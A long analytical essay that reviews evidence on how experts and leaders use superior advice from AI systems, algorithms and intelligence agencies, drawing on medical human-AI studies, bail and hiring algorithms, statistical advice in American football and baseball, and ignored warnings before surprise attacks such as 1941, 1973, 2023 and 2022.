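The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although it is significantly higher than the figure for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines parts that people do better with routine parts they can leave to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each gave a complete answer, and the person chose between them. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

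One of the studies they included tested an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Share of AI's advantage gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
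| Dermatology questions with CORA | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 71% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | None to gain |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. They may be right, but the same pattern could appear even if both groups judged the AI's advice equally well. Suppose that people's errors are independent of the AI's, and that in both tasks they accept 60% of the AI's useful corrections and 30% of its harmful ones. They would score about 83% on the birds, better than people or the AI alone, and about 70% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone. The real bird classifiers did better than 83%, so they probably had some extra skill at judging the advice. Still, a general staff that judges advice no worse than other experts could get worse results than its superhuman advisor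 would alone.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found better results in studies that told participants after each decision whether they had been right. Explanations tended to help only when participants also received this feedback. Leaders seldom get such feedback, so the less favourable results probably better predict how they would do.

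Later medical reviews reached similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a synthesis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they formed their own judgement first, which is consistent with the finding that early advice has more influence.

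*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of doctors working with language models. In the two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, doctors with AI did about 5 points better on average, but a new study could plausibly find anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors using it did not always outperform it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for the team, but they usually measured task performance rather than patient outcomes.

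### Why experts lose part of the advantage

Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' estimates of the same case with and without the AI, and worked out how much weight they gave to each source of evidence. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

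A perfect reasoner would give both a weight of 1, after counting only what the AI adds to the person's own evidence. For example, if a radiologist thinks a disease is 20% likely and new evidence from the AI should multiply the odds by nine, the estimate should rise to 69%. With the weights above, it rises only to 34%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise found that people held on to their first assessment after receiving an AI recommendation, even though the AI was often more accurate.

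Giving the AI too little weight wastes part of its advantage, but Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that this error alone cannot make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Decisions get worse when experts treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist who has studied the X-ray thinks this patient is 60% likely to have it. The AI says 30%. A radiologist who treats that as an independent opinion will become more confident that the patient has the condition, because 30% is three times the usual rate. But the AI has looked at the same X-ray and found it less suspicious than the radiologist did, which is usually a reason to become less confident.

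In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own information would have moved them in the wrong direction. These were among the cases in which seeing the prediction made them less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves more generally that an informative AI signal can make a person's decisions worse if the person misjudges how much their information overlaps with the AI's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that, depending on the AI's ability and this overlap, the worker and the AI may do better together than either alone, the AI's advice may harm the worker's decisions, or it may be best to let the AI decide.

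A cabinet could make the same mistake if the advisor and the head of intelligence both based their predictions of peace on the same intercepted phone calls.

The AI's predictions made the radiologists in Agarwal's study more accurate when they had been uncertain, but less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. This may be partly because confident radiologists are usually right, so changing their assessment is more likely to introduce an error.

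Bad advice from a machine can also mislead experts, and long experience protects them only partly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 real mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment does not measure how well a real AI would do alone.

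The same experts may therefore trust a machine too little at some times and too much at others. They would accept more of its errors if told to trust it more, and reject more of its good advice if told to be sceptical. It would help if they were better at telling its good advice from its errors, but Chanda's doctors looked for the kind of evidence that should have helped them do this and still did worse than CORA alone.

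### Judges and hiring managers

Experts also override algorithms outside medicine, though it is harder to establish what would have happened if they hadn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored defendants on factors such as criminal record and age at first arrest, and recommended whether to release or detain them. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and over half of those to detain, or 18% overall.

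A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them commit offences or fail to appear in court, even if the judge predicts risk well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which was possible because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so defendants whom one judge detained resembled some whom a more lenient judge had released.

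The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly seven in ten would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still have had other aims, but the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. The study compares the algorithm alone with judges who saw its recommendations, and does not measure how well the judges would have done without them.

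The worse judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A prime minister might likewise reject a sound recommendation because an earlier one, on a different subject, went memorably wrong.

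Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 companies that hired workers for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whoever they liked. Half of the workers left within about three months, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that testing made workers stay about 15% longer.

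Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a green or yellow applicant for a red one. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. These managers did not seem to be giving up longer tenure for higher productivity, because their hires were no more productive in the companies that recorded output per hour.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bail. The researchers could not see job offers, so managers may have made some exceptions because every green applicant had turned the job down. Nobody randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. Because the companies never hired strictly by the test, the researchers also could not directly observe how well the test would have done alone.

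### Good reasons to override

Some people who override a machine have information it lacks. In Agarwal's study, clinical histories, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy by about 4%. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions and their judgements would have been more accurate than 86%. So the radiologists had something to contribute, but most did not combine it with the AI's prediction in a way that improved the result.

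About a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar scores and records, but seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A government would find it hard to identify in advance which of its own decision-makers had this skill, since seniority would not predict it and a cabinet makes too few decisions of any one kind to measure it.

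Private information is a weaker reason to override an advisor that can take it into account. If the prime minister has learned in confidence that the neighbour's president is dying, the obvious thing to do is tell the advisor and ask again. That wasn't possible with Agarwal's AI, which could only read X-rays, or with the bail algorithm, which could only add up points. The prime minister would still have reason to override a superhuman advisor if the information were too secret to share with it or hard to put into words.

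The machine may also be worse than its owners believe. Sánchez mentions a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so nurses who ignored many of its alarms may have been right to do so.

Professionals also have to consider who will take the blame. A radiologist who accepts an AI's all-clear and misses a cancer may face a lawsuit, so ordering another test can be safer for the radiologist even when the AI is probably right. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether such fears explained their results, but found that radiologists lowered their estimates of disease when the AI was confident that the patient was healthy. Radiologists who feared blame should have been willing to raise their estimates after seeing the AI's prediction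 but not to lower them.

Liability can also make people more willing to follow a machine. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations to judges. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which suggests that they protected judges from blame if a defendant reoffended. Judges also follow advice more when it protects them from voters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges just before a re-election vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Rates of misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour. Advice to withdraw an army gives a prime minister little such protection, because voters would blame the prime minister for an invasion whatever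 the machine had recommended.

### Combining judgements and dividing the cases

Combining people's judgements with a machine's can still improve on the machine's alone, without anyone having to choose between them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. People and AI models made their diagnoses separately, and combining the two was more accurate than combining only people's or only AI models' diagnoses. People and AI tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. This works only if people's errors stay different from the AI's and their judgements are good enough to improve the result. A superhuman advisor might be so much better than the general staff that the best way of combining their judgements would give the staff's almost no weight.

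Another solution is to decide in advance who handles which cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one common finding on chest X-rays. Under this division, the AI decides the cases where it is confident, and radiologists decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. Compared with leaving everything to radiologists, this would reduce serious mistakes and save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. Radiologists would take part in about half of the cases even if missing a disease were extremely harmful. If they correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own, the best division would let them use the AI's prediction in many more cases.

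Few researchers have tested dividing a task between people and AI in advance. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis did so, and in those the two together did slightly better than the stronger one alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Screening programmes have gone further. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the AI sorted the mammograms by risk so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Sánchez also describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI checked for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its decisions. It identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

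A prime minister could adopt a similar rule by promising to follow the advisor whenever it is highly confident and to decide alone otherwise. A radiologist never sees the X-rays that the AI handles, so cannot interfere. But if the advisor can only recommend, the prime minister still makes every decision and can break the rule as soon as it requires something alarming.

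## Career risk and the slow acceptance of statistics in professional sport

Elected judges followed an algorithm more closely when its advice protected them from blame. A superhuman advisor's most valuable advice would often expose leaders to blame, because a leader who acts on it and fails will look foolish as well as unlucky. Professional sport has a long record of how people treat advice like this. Coaches and managers ignored statistical advice that was public and that anyone could check, even though following it would have won games worth a lot of money.

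Career risk is the danger that a manager will lose their job over a decision, regardless of whether it helps the organisation. Suppose a conventional choice fails 30% of the time and an unorthodox one fails 20% of the time, but employers blame a manager twice as much for an unorthodox failure. The manager's expected blame is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the conventional choice and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the unorthodox one, so a manager who mainly wants to keep the job will rationally refuse the better option. Such a manager refuses good advice whenever the ratio of blame (here 2) is greater than the ratio of failure rates (here 1.5).

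### Romer and the fourth down

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. On fourth down, most teams either punt the ball far downfield to the opponent or, if they are close enough, kick for a field goal worth three points. They can also "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if they fail, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

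The economist David Romer tested these choices in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005), using records of 732 National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000. He first estimated what each position on the field was worth, in points, to the team with the ball:

value of a position = average of (points scored before the next position ± value of the next position)

The sign is positive if the team still has the ball and negative if the opponent has it. Each value depends on the others, so Romer estimated them all together. He compared the average result of kicking with the average result of going for it. Teams went for it too rarely to provide enough data, so he used third-down plays, where they try to do nearly the same thing. He looked only at the first quarter of each game, when the score and the clock affect choices least.

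| Better choice on average | Fourth downs | Teams kicked | Teams went for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 1,604 | 1,595 | 9 |
| Go for it | 1,068 | 959 | 109 |

Coaches agreed with the calculation on 64% of fourth downs, but on only 10% of those where it favoured the bolder choice. As with the leader who followed 76% of an advisor's recommendations, the overall rate of agreement does not show which decisions lost value.

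Some of these choices had a clearly better option. Two yards from the opponent's goal line, a field goal is almost certain to score three points, while going for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven. Both average three points, but a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponent with the ball near its own goal line. Romer calculated that going for it was worthwhile if it succeeded more than 18% of the time. It succeeded about 45% of the time, yet teams kicked in all nine such cases.

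A closer decision shows how career risk could produce this caution. Early in a game, a team needs one yard and is between 35 and 40 yards from the opponent's goal line. Romer estimated that punting gives it a 51% chance of winning the game. Going for it works 64% of the time. The team's chance of winning is 57% if it succeeds and 47% if it fails, or about 53% overall (0.64 × 57% + 0.36 × 47%).

| Choice | Win | Lose without a failed attempt | Lose after a failed attempt |
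|---|---|---|---|
| Punt | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Go for it | 53% | 28% | 19% |

Going for it on fourth down prevents about one loss in twenty, but 19% of the games in which a coach does so end in a loss that people can trace to that gamble. If they blame the coach even 13% more for such a loss than for an ordinary one, and give no extra credit for success, punting is safer for the coach's career. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) points out that nobody sees the first down a team would have made if it hadn't punted.

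Romer also considered a simpler explanation, that coaches wanted to win but relied on intuition and misjudged the odds. He expected better data to change their behaviour if they had misjudged the odds, but not if they or their fans disliked the risk. Their behaviour did change, which favours the simpler explanation. But career risk can also decline, because a failed attempt is no longer unorthodox once enough other coaches have tried the same thing.

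### How long football took

Virgil Carter, a professional quarterback, and Robert Machol published evidence in 1978 that teams were too cautious on fourth down. According to Scientific American, teams still went for it instead of kicking on only about 14% of fourth downs between 2002 and 2006.

Coaches who went for it on fourth down risked heavy criticism if the play failed. In November 2009 Bill Belichick, who had already won three championships with New England, went for it on his own 28-yard line late in a game against Indianapolis. The attempt narrowly failed and Indianapolis won. Bleacher Report's *Are NFL Teams Making a Mistake by Punting on 4th Down?* recalls weeks of criticism, and a coach with a weaker record might have lost his job. Brian Burke, a football analyst, defended the decision, estimating that the play had a 60% chance of succeeding and that success would have ended the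 game (The Ringer's *Go for It*, 2019).

Fourth-down attempts rose quickly after Philadelphia won the championship for the 2017 season with an aggressive approach. In the final, it scored a touchdown on fourth down from one yard out, a situation in which Romer had found that teams kicked about half the time. But Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, found that between 2018 and 2022 coaches still went for it in only 49% of the cases where they clearly should have, while they kicked in 91% of the cases where they clearly should have kicked.

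The latest complete season, 2025, set a record. With one week left, teams had gone for it on fourth down 837 times and succeeded 462 times, more than twice as often as in 2017 (Fox Sports, *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*). That is about 1.6 attempts per team per game, compared with 3.5 punts. If each team also tried about two field goals a game, teams went for it on roughly 23% of fourth downs. Punts fell partly for other reasons, including a new kickoff rule and better kickers.

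The change is still incomplete. Sean McVay, the Los Angeles Rams' coach, used to go for it in fewer than 30% of favourable cases, the lowest share in the league. *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs*, on the Rams' website, reports that he raised this to just under 60%, which ranked only 13th of 32 teams. Expectations have also changed. In October 2026 Detroit's Dan Campbell went for it on his own 24-yard line late in a game, closer to his own goal than Belichick had been. Smith (2026), in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more*, called the decision surprising but said it bolstered Campbell's reputation for aggression.

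### Moneyball and the price of getting on base

Baseball teams seem to have corrected a similar mistake faster. Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* (2003) described how the Oakland Athletics, a team with little money, won games by hiring players who had a high on-base percentage and whom other teams undervalued. On-base percentage is the share of a batter's turns that end with him safely on base, including by a walk, which he earns by not swinging at bad pitches.

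Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested whether baseball teams underpaid players for getting on base by comparing how much each skill contributed to winning with how much teams paid for it. In the first four years of their data, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Moneyball Confirmed*, a slugging percentage 0.1 higher went with 23% to 36% more pay, depending on the year. Getting on base did more to win games, but the same increase in on-base percentage in those years went with between 1% less and 15% more pay, and none of the on-base effects was statistically significant. The underpayment disappeared in 2004, the year after *Moneyball* was published (*A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis*).

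Later researchers disagree about whether the book permanently changed players' pay. *Moneyball After 10 Years* finds that on-base percentage came to matter more for the pay of free agents, players who can sign with any team. Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, find that it did not. Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation*, reproduced Hakes and Sauer's results but doubted that their model held for newer data. The evidence that teams originally mispriced on-base percentage is stronger than the evidence on how quickly they corrected it.

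Even if the correction took only a year, the ideas behind it were old. The writer Bill James had been publishing statistical analyses of baseball since 1977. But once a few teams believed these ideas, pay could adjust quickly, because it takes only two interested bidders to raise a player's price. In football, each coach has to be persuaded separately to change his fourth-down decisions. A government with a superhuman advisor is more like the football team, since the benefit depends on whether its own leader believes the advice.

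### Draft picks

Each year NFL teams take turns choosing new players, and they can trade their places in the order. Cade Massey, who later helped introduce the term "algorithm aversion", and the economist Richard Thaler studied these trades in *The Loser's Curse* (2013). They worked out each pick's market value from what teams exchanged for it, and compared this with its surplus value, meaning what the chosen player's performance was worth minus what the team paid him. They found that teams significantly overvalued the top picks, despite high stakes and plenty of opportunity to learn.

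A team that wants a rare star may have reason to give up more than the average surplus suggests, because only a few players can be on the field at once. The league also cut the pay of top picks sharply in 2011, which made them a better bargain than they were in the years Massey and Thaler studied.

A manager who trades away a high pick also takes a career risk, because everyone can watch the player he might have had. In 2016 the Cleveland Browns, whose owner had put a lawyer and a former baseball analyst in charge of strategy, traded the second pick to Philadelphia for several lower ones. Philadelphia chose the quarterback Carson Wentz, who was soon among the best players in the league. Cleveland won one game in two seasons, and its owner dismissed the lawyer, Sashi Brown, before the second season ended. Cleveland had many other problems, but critics could point to Wentz as the player it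 had passed up.

### Resistance inside teams

Teams that had the right analysis did not always use it. In Lewis's account, Oakland's scouts judged young players largely by their build and athletic ability, and the general manager, Billy Beane, overruled them based on college statistics. Three years later, Lewis wrote for ESPN that baseball insiders had generally dismissed his book, and that football had resisted Romer's analysis in the same way. In Cleveland, the coach, Hue Jackson, openly disagreed with the executives who chose his players.

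Ben Lindbergh and Sam Miller, two baseball writers, described the problem from the analysts' side in *The Only Rule Is It Has to Work* (2016). In 2015 the Sonoma Stompers, a small professional team in California, let them run its baseball operations. They found some good players by searching the statistics of college players the major leagues had passed over. Changing tactics was harder. They wanted to bring in their best relief pitcher when the game was most in danger, instead of saving him for the end, and to position fielders according to data. The team's manager resisted, and the writers often hesitated to insist because they feared losing the players' trust.

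They also had little chance to prove they were right. Tactics that raised a team's chance of winning each game from 50% to 55% would add four wins over a season of about 80 games, but luck alone typically moves the total by four or five. A superhuman advisor would be in a weaker position than Lindbergh and Miller, who at least had formal authority over the team.

### What changed minds

New owners could remove much of the career risk. John Henry, who had made a fortune trading commodities with statistical models, led the group that bought the Boston Red Sox in 2002. The team hired Bill James that year and won the championship in 2004, its first since 1918. A manager under an owner like Henry had less reason to fear that an unorthodox decision would end his career if it failed.

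Other teams promoted people who already believed in the methods. Andrew Friedman, a former Wall Street analyst, took over baseball operations at Tampa Bay after the 2005 season, and his low-payroll team reached the World Series three years later. Such promotions did not always last, and Los Angeles, which hired Beane's former assistant Paul DePodesta in 2004, fired him after a losing season the following year.

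Rivals' wins also helped persuade teams, though a championship is weak evidence for any one tactic. Philadelphia's victory probably persuaded more coaches than Romer's analysis of 732 games did. That victory came almost forty years after Carter and Machol's paper. In baseball, about 27 years passed between James's first publication and the apparent correction in pay. Much of the change came from replacing decision-makers, and Romer noted that more than a fifth of NFL coaches lost or left their jobs each year.

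### When the sceptics had a point

Coaches often objected that they knew things the statistics left out, such as an injury or a weakness in the opposing defence. Romer tested this by checking how their attempts on fourth down turned out. If coaches had been going for it only when they knew their chances were unusually good, the attempts should have turned out much better than average, but they turned out almost exactly as well as ordinary third-down plays.

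The sceptics had a stronger case when they doubted the models' precision. Brill and colleagues examined a 2023 decision in which New England trailed by four points, 17 yards from the goal line, and needed three yards for a first down. Their model gave the team a 40.8% chance of winning if it went for it and 39.7% if it tried a field goal. When they refitted the model to resampled versions of the historical data, 44% of the refitted models gave the kick the better chance of winning. A popular public model had rated the case for going for it as strong.

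Brill and colleagues had 229,635 first-down plays, but these came from only 4,101 games. All the plays in a game share one result, so the data contain less information than the number of plays suggests. The researchers could be confident about the best choice on just 48% of fourth downs. A coach who ignored a model's advice on the others may have lost nothing. But this uncertainty cannot explain why coaches kicked so often when the case for going for it was clear.

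Models can also give conflicting estimates. In January 2026, in the game that would decide who reached the final, Denver led New England 7–0 and needed one yard. Its coach, Sean Payton, passed up a short field goal to try for the yard, and the attempt failed. One model estimated that the decision had raised Denver's chance of winning from 67.2% to 69.3%, while another estimated that the decision had lowered it from 66% to 64% (NESN, *Did Sean Payton Mess Up With Controversial Decision Vs. Patriots*, 2026). Denver lost 10–7 (AP, *Sean Payton's gamble*, 2026). The commentator Booger McFarland said he didn't care what analytics showed and that Payton should have kicked (Awful Announcing, 2026).

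Caution can also be correct for a particular team. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that Seattle made the fewest fourth-down attempts in the league between 2021 and 2025, yet its decisions matched PFF's model 79.8% of the time, the second-highest rate in the league. In baseball, advice can lose its value once everyone follows it. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* suggests that when teams compete for a fashionable skill, a manager who ignores the statistics may do better for a while.

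### How far the comparison goes

NFL teams face several thousand fourth downs a season, in public and under the same rules. A coach can watch rivals take a risk before he takes it himself, and each attempt makes the next one look less strange. The prime minister cannot first watch other governments withdraw their brigades on an AI's advice, so a failed withdrawal would look unorthodox no matter how long the advisor had been in use. Voters also cannot promise to forgive the failure, as a team's owner can.

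The advice in sport was also easy to understand. Anyone who knows the rules can follow Romer's argument about the two-yard line in a few minutes, so the coaches who resisted it for years couldn't claim that it was too hard to understand. The prime minister would face a career risk too, but could also object that the advice is opaque.

But coaches gave up little by refusing. Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would bring a team slightly more than one extra win every three seasons, so even a little extra blame could outweigh the benefit. A superhuman advisor might offer far more. If its advice would cut the chance of a war from 40% to 10%, a leader concerned only with blame should follow it unless an unorthodox failure would bring more than four times as much blame as a conventional one. But the leader would have to believe both figures without being able to check them against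 thousands of earlier withdrawals.

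## Leaders who did not act on warnings of surprise attack

National leaders have sometimes rejected warnings of attack that could have saved whole armies, and archives and inquiries record their reasons in detail. These warnings resemble superhuman advice because intelligence agencies hide their sources, so the leader often cannot examine the evidence behind them.

A surprise attack can succeed because no warning reached the leader, or because the leader did not believe the warning or believed it but did not act. Several of these failures can occur in the same case. Better intelligence helps most when there was no warning, and may not help at all when a leader believes the warning but is unwilling to accept the consequences of responding. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) cites the American analyst Cynthia Grabo's view that a warning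 does not exist until it has reached the policymaker. By that standard, a report that reaches a colonel but not the prime minister is not a warning to the prime minister.

| Case | No warning reached them | Did not believe it | Believed it but held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1941 | | Stalin | |
| Israel, 1973 | Ministers, about their own analysts' alarm | The head of military intelligence | The prime minister and defence minister, on the last morning |
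| Israel, 2023 | The chief of staff | Most senior officers who knew of the plan | |
| Ukraine, 2022 | | Kyiv, Paris and Berlin | Kyiv, in part |

### Stalin in 1941

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings by one count, according to *What Stalin Knew* (Steury 2006), a CIA historian's review of David Murphy's book of that name. The warnings came from Soviet agents across Europe and in Japan, and from Churchill and Roosevelt. Many were exact, but they conflicted. History News Network describes reports that Germany would declare war in March 1941, invade on 20 May, or invade in the second half of June. A warning of an attack in May may have been correct when it was given, because Hitler had ordered his army to be ready by 15 May and then postponed the attack. Kirill Anderson, a historian interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings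 of invasion*, thinks Stalin knew Germany was preparing for war and was mainly unsure when it would come.

Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain, and the Germans encouraged this belief. Murphy found two letters in Russian sources in which Hitler claimed that his troops were in the east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain, though some may question the letters' authenticity. Stalin dismissed reports that contradicted his belief as disinformation or provocation. His officers had good reason not to press him. Ivan Proskurov, a head of military intelligence who insisted on telling him the truth, was shot in October 1941, while his successor, who suppressed or altered unwelcome reports, prospered.

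Stalin also feared that preparing for war would start one. The fear had some basis, because Germany had answered Russia's mobilisation in 1914 by declaring war. But it does not explain why he did not disperse the many aircraft that sat exposed on their airfields, since doing so would have taken little effort and threatened nobody. The Germans destroyed them on the first day.

Steury thinks Murphy counts some ambiguous evidence as warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940 that may have been unrelated to an invasion. He still agrees that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring it.

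### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to recover the Sinai peninsula, which it had lost in 1967. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war, which cost at least ten million dollars. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack was unlikely. Egypt did not attack, which made Zeira's judgement look better than Dayan's and Elazar's.

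Zeira believed that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could reach Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Egypt had also repeatedly called up and released its reservists that year, so its final preparations looked like another exercise. According to Brookings, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel on 25 September and warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack. By 5 October, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but ministers and generals did not know this.

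Dayan and Elazar were uneasy but trusted a set of taps on Arab communication lines to warn them in time. The Forward reports that, according to the analyst Uri Bar-Joseph, Zeira told them he had activated the taps when he had not, so they were reassured when no warning came.

Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October, although Zeira still rated the chance of war as extremely low. That night an Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would begin the next day. The next morning, Meir approved a large call-up of reserves. But she and Dayan rejected Elazar's proposed pre-emptive air strike because of the diplomatic risk, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had warned her not to shoot first, and she feared losing American support (Jewish Virtual Library's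 *The Yom Kippur War*). Egypt and Syria attacked at 1:50 that afternoon, before the reserves could reach the front. Israel suffered more than 8,000 casualties in the war (The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014)).

Meir may have been right not to strike first, since Israel came to depend on an American airlift of weapons during the war. A leader who believes a warning and holds back has not necessarily made a mistake.

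### Israel before 7 October 2023

About 5,500 attackers from Gaza entered Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence on 7 October 2023, according to army findings reported by JNS. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had known for five years about Hamas's plan for such an attack, which Israel called "Jericho Wall".

According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence uncovered an early version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and brought it to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention. The intelligence services obtained a detailed version in May 2022. The plan described a far larger attack than the army's Southern Command had prepared for. The command's most extreme scenario involved six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers.

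Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces and would not carry it out soon. They believed Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. In July 2023 Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, reported that Hamas had held exercises that matched the plan (The Jerusalem Post). Only two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied to one of them, known as V, "It sounds imaginary to me" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). After another warning in late September, the intelligence officer of the division guarding Gaza decided to discuss the matter after the holiday of Sukkot (The Jerusalem Post, *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence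 officer*), which ended the evening before the attack.

Others never received the warning, including Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023 and learned of the plan only after the war had begun. Some senior officers who read the plan that year did not know that its core dated from 2018. According to Ynet's sources, Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing it. Posting a few more companies on the border over the holidays would have been a small precaution, while attacking Hamas first would have been a much larger undertaking and would have reversed the government's policy.

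A military review led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, examined 25 earlier inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. Its summary, released in November 2025, concluded that a lack of information did not cause the surprise (Lappin). It listed the failure to engage with "Jericho Wall" as a separate cause (Israel National News). Another retired general, Roni Numa, was still investigating the army's handling of the plan in July 2026 (Israel National News), but his mandate does not cover politicians. On 25 November 2026 parliament voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill for a state commission with broad investigative powers. The bill must pass three more readings (The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026)). The public record of what ministers knew is likely to change.

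### Ukraine and its allies in 2022

American intelligence indicated in October 2021 that Russia was likely to launch a major attack on Ukraine. The United States and Britain warned Kyiv and their allies, and the Biden administration published Russian plans to try to deter or disrupt the invasion (US Department of Defense (2026)). The warnings gave detailed information about troops but were less reliable about timing. Gustafson and colleagues report that officials thought an attack was likely on 20 January and Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. On 18 February he warned that it would come within the week, and Russia invaded on 24 February (The Intercept (2022)).

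French and German intelligence could see the Russian troops too, but disagreed with the Americans and British about what Putin would do with them. The French thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The cost was high, but Russia invaded anyway. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024) reports that officials in Berlin also believed the cost would deter Moscow. One of its interviewees said that people were sceptical of the American and British assessments because they did not know the sources. Both governments also remembered American claims about Iraq's weapons, which had proved false.

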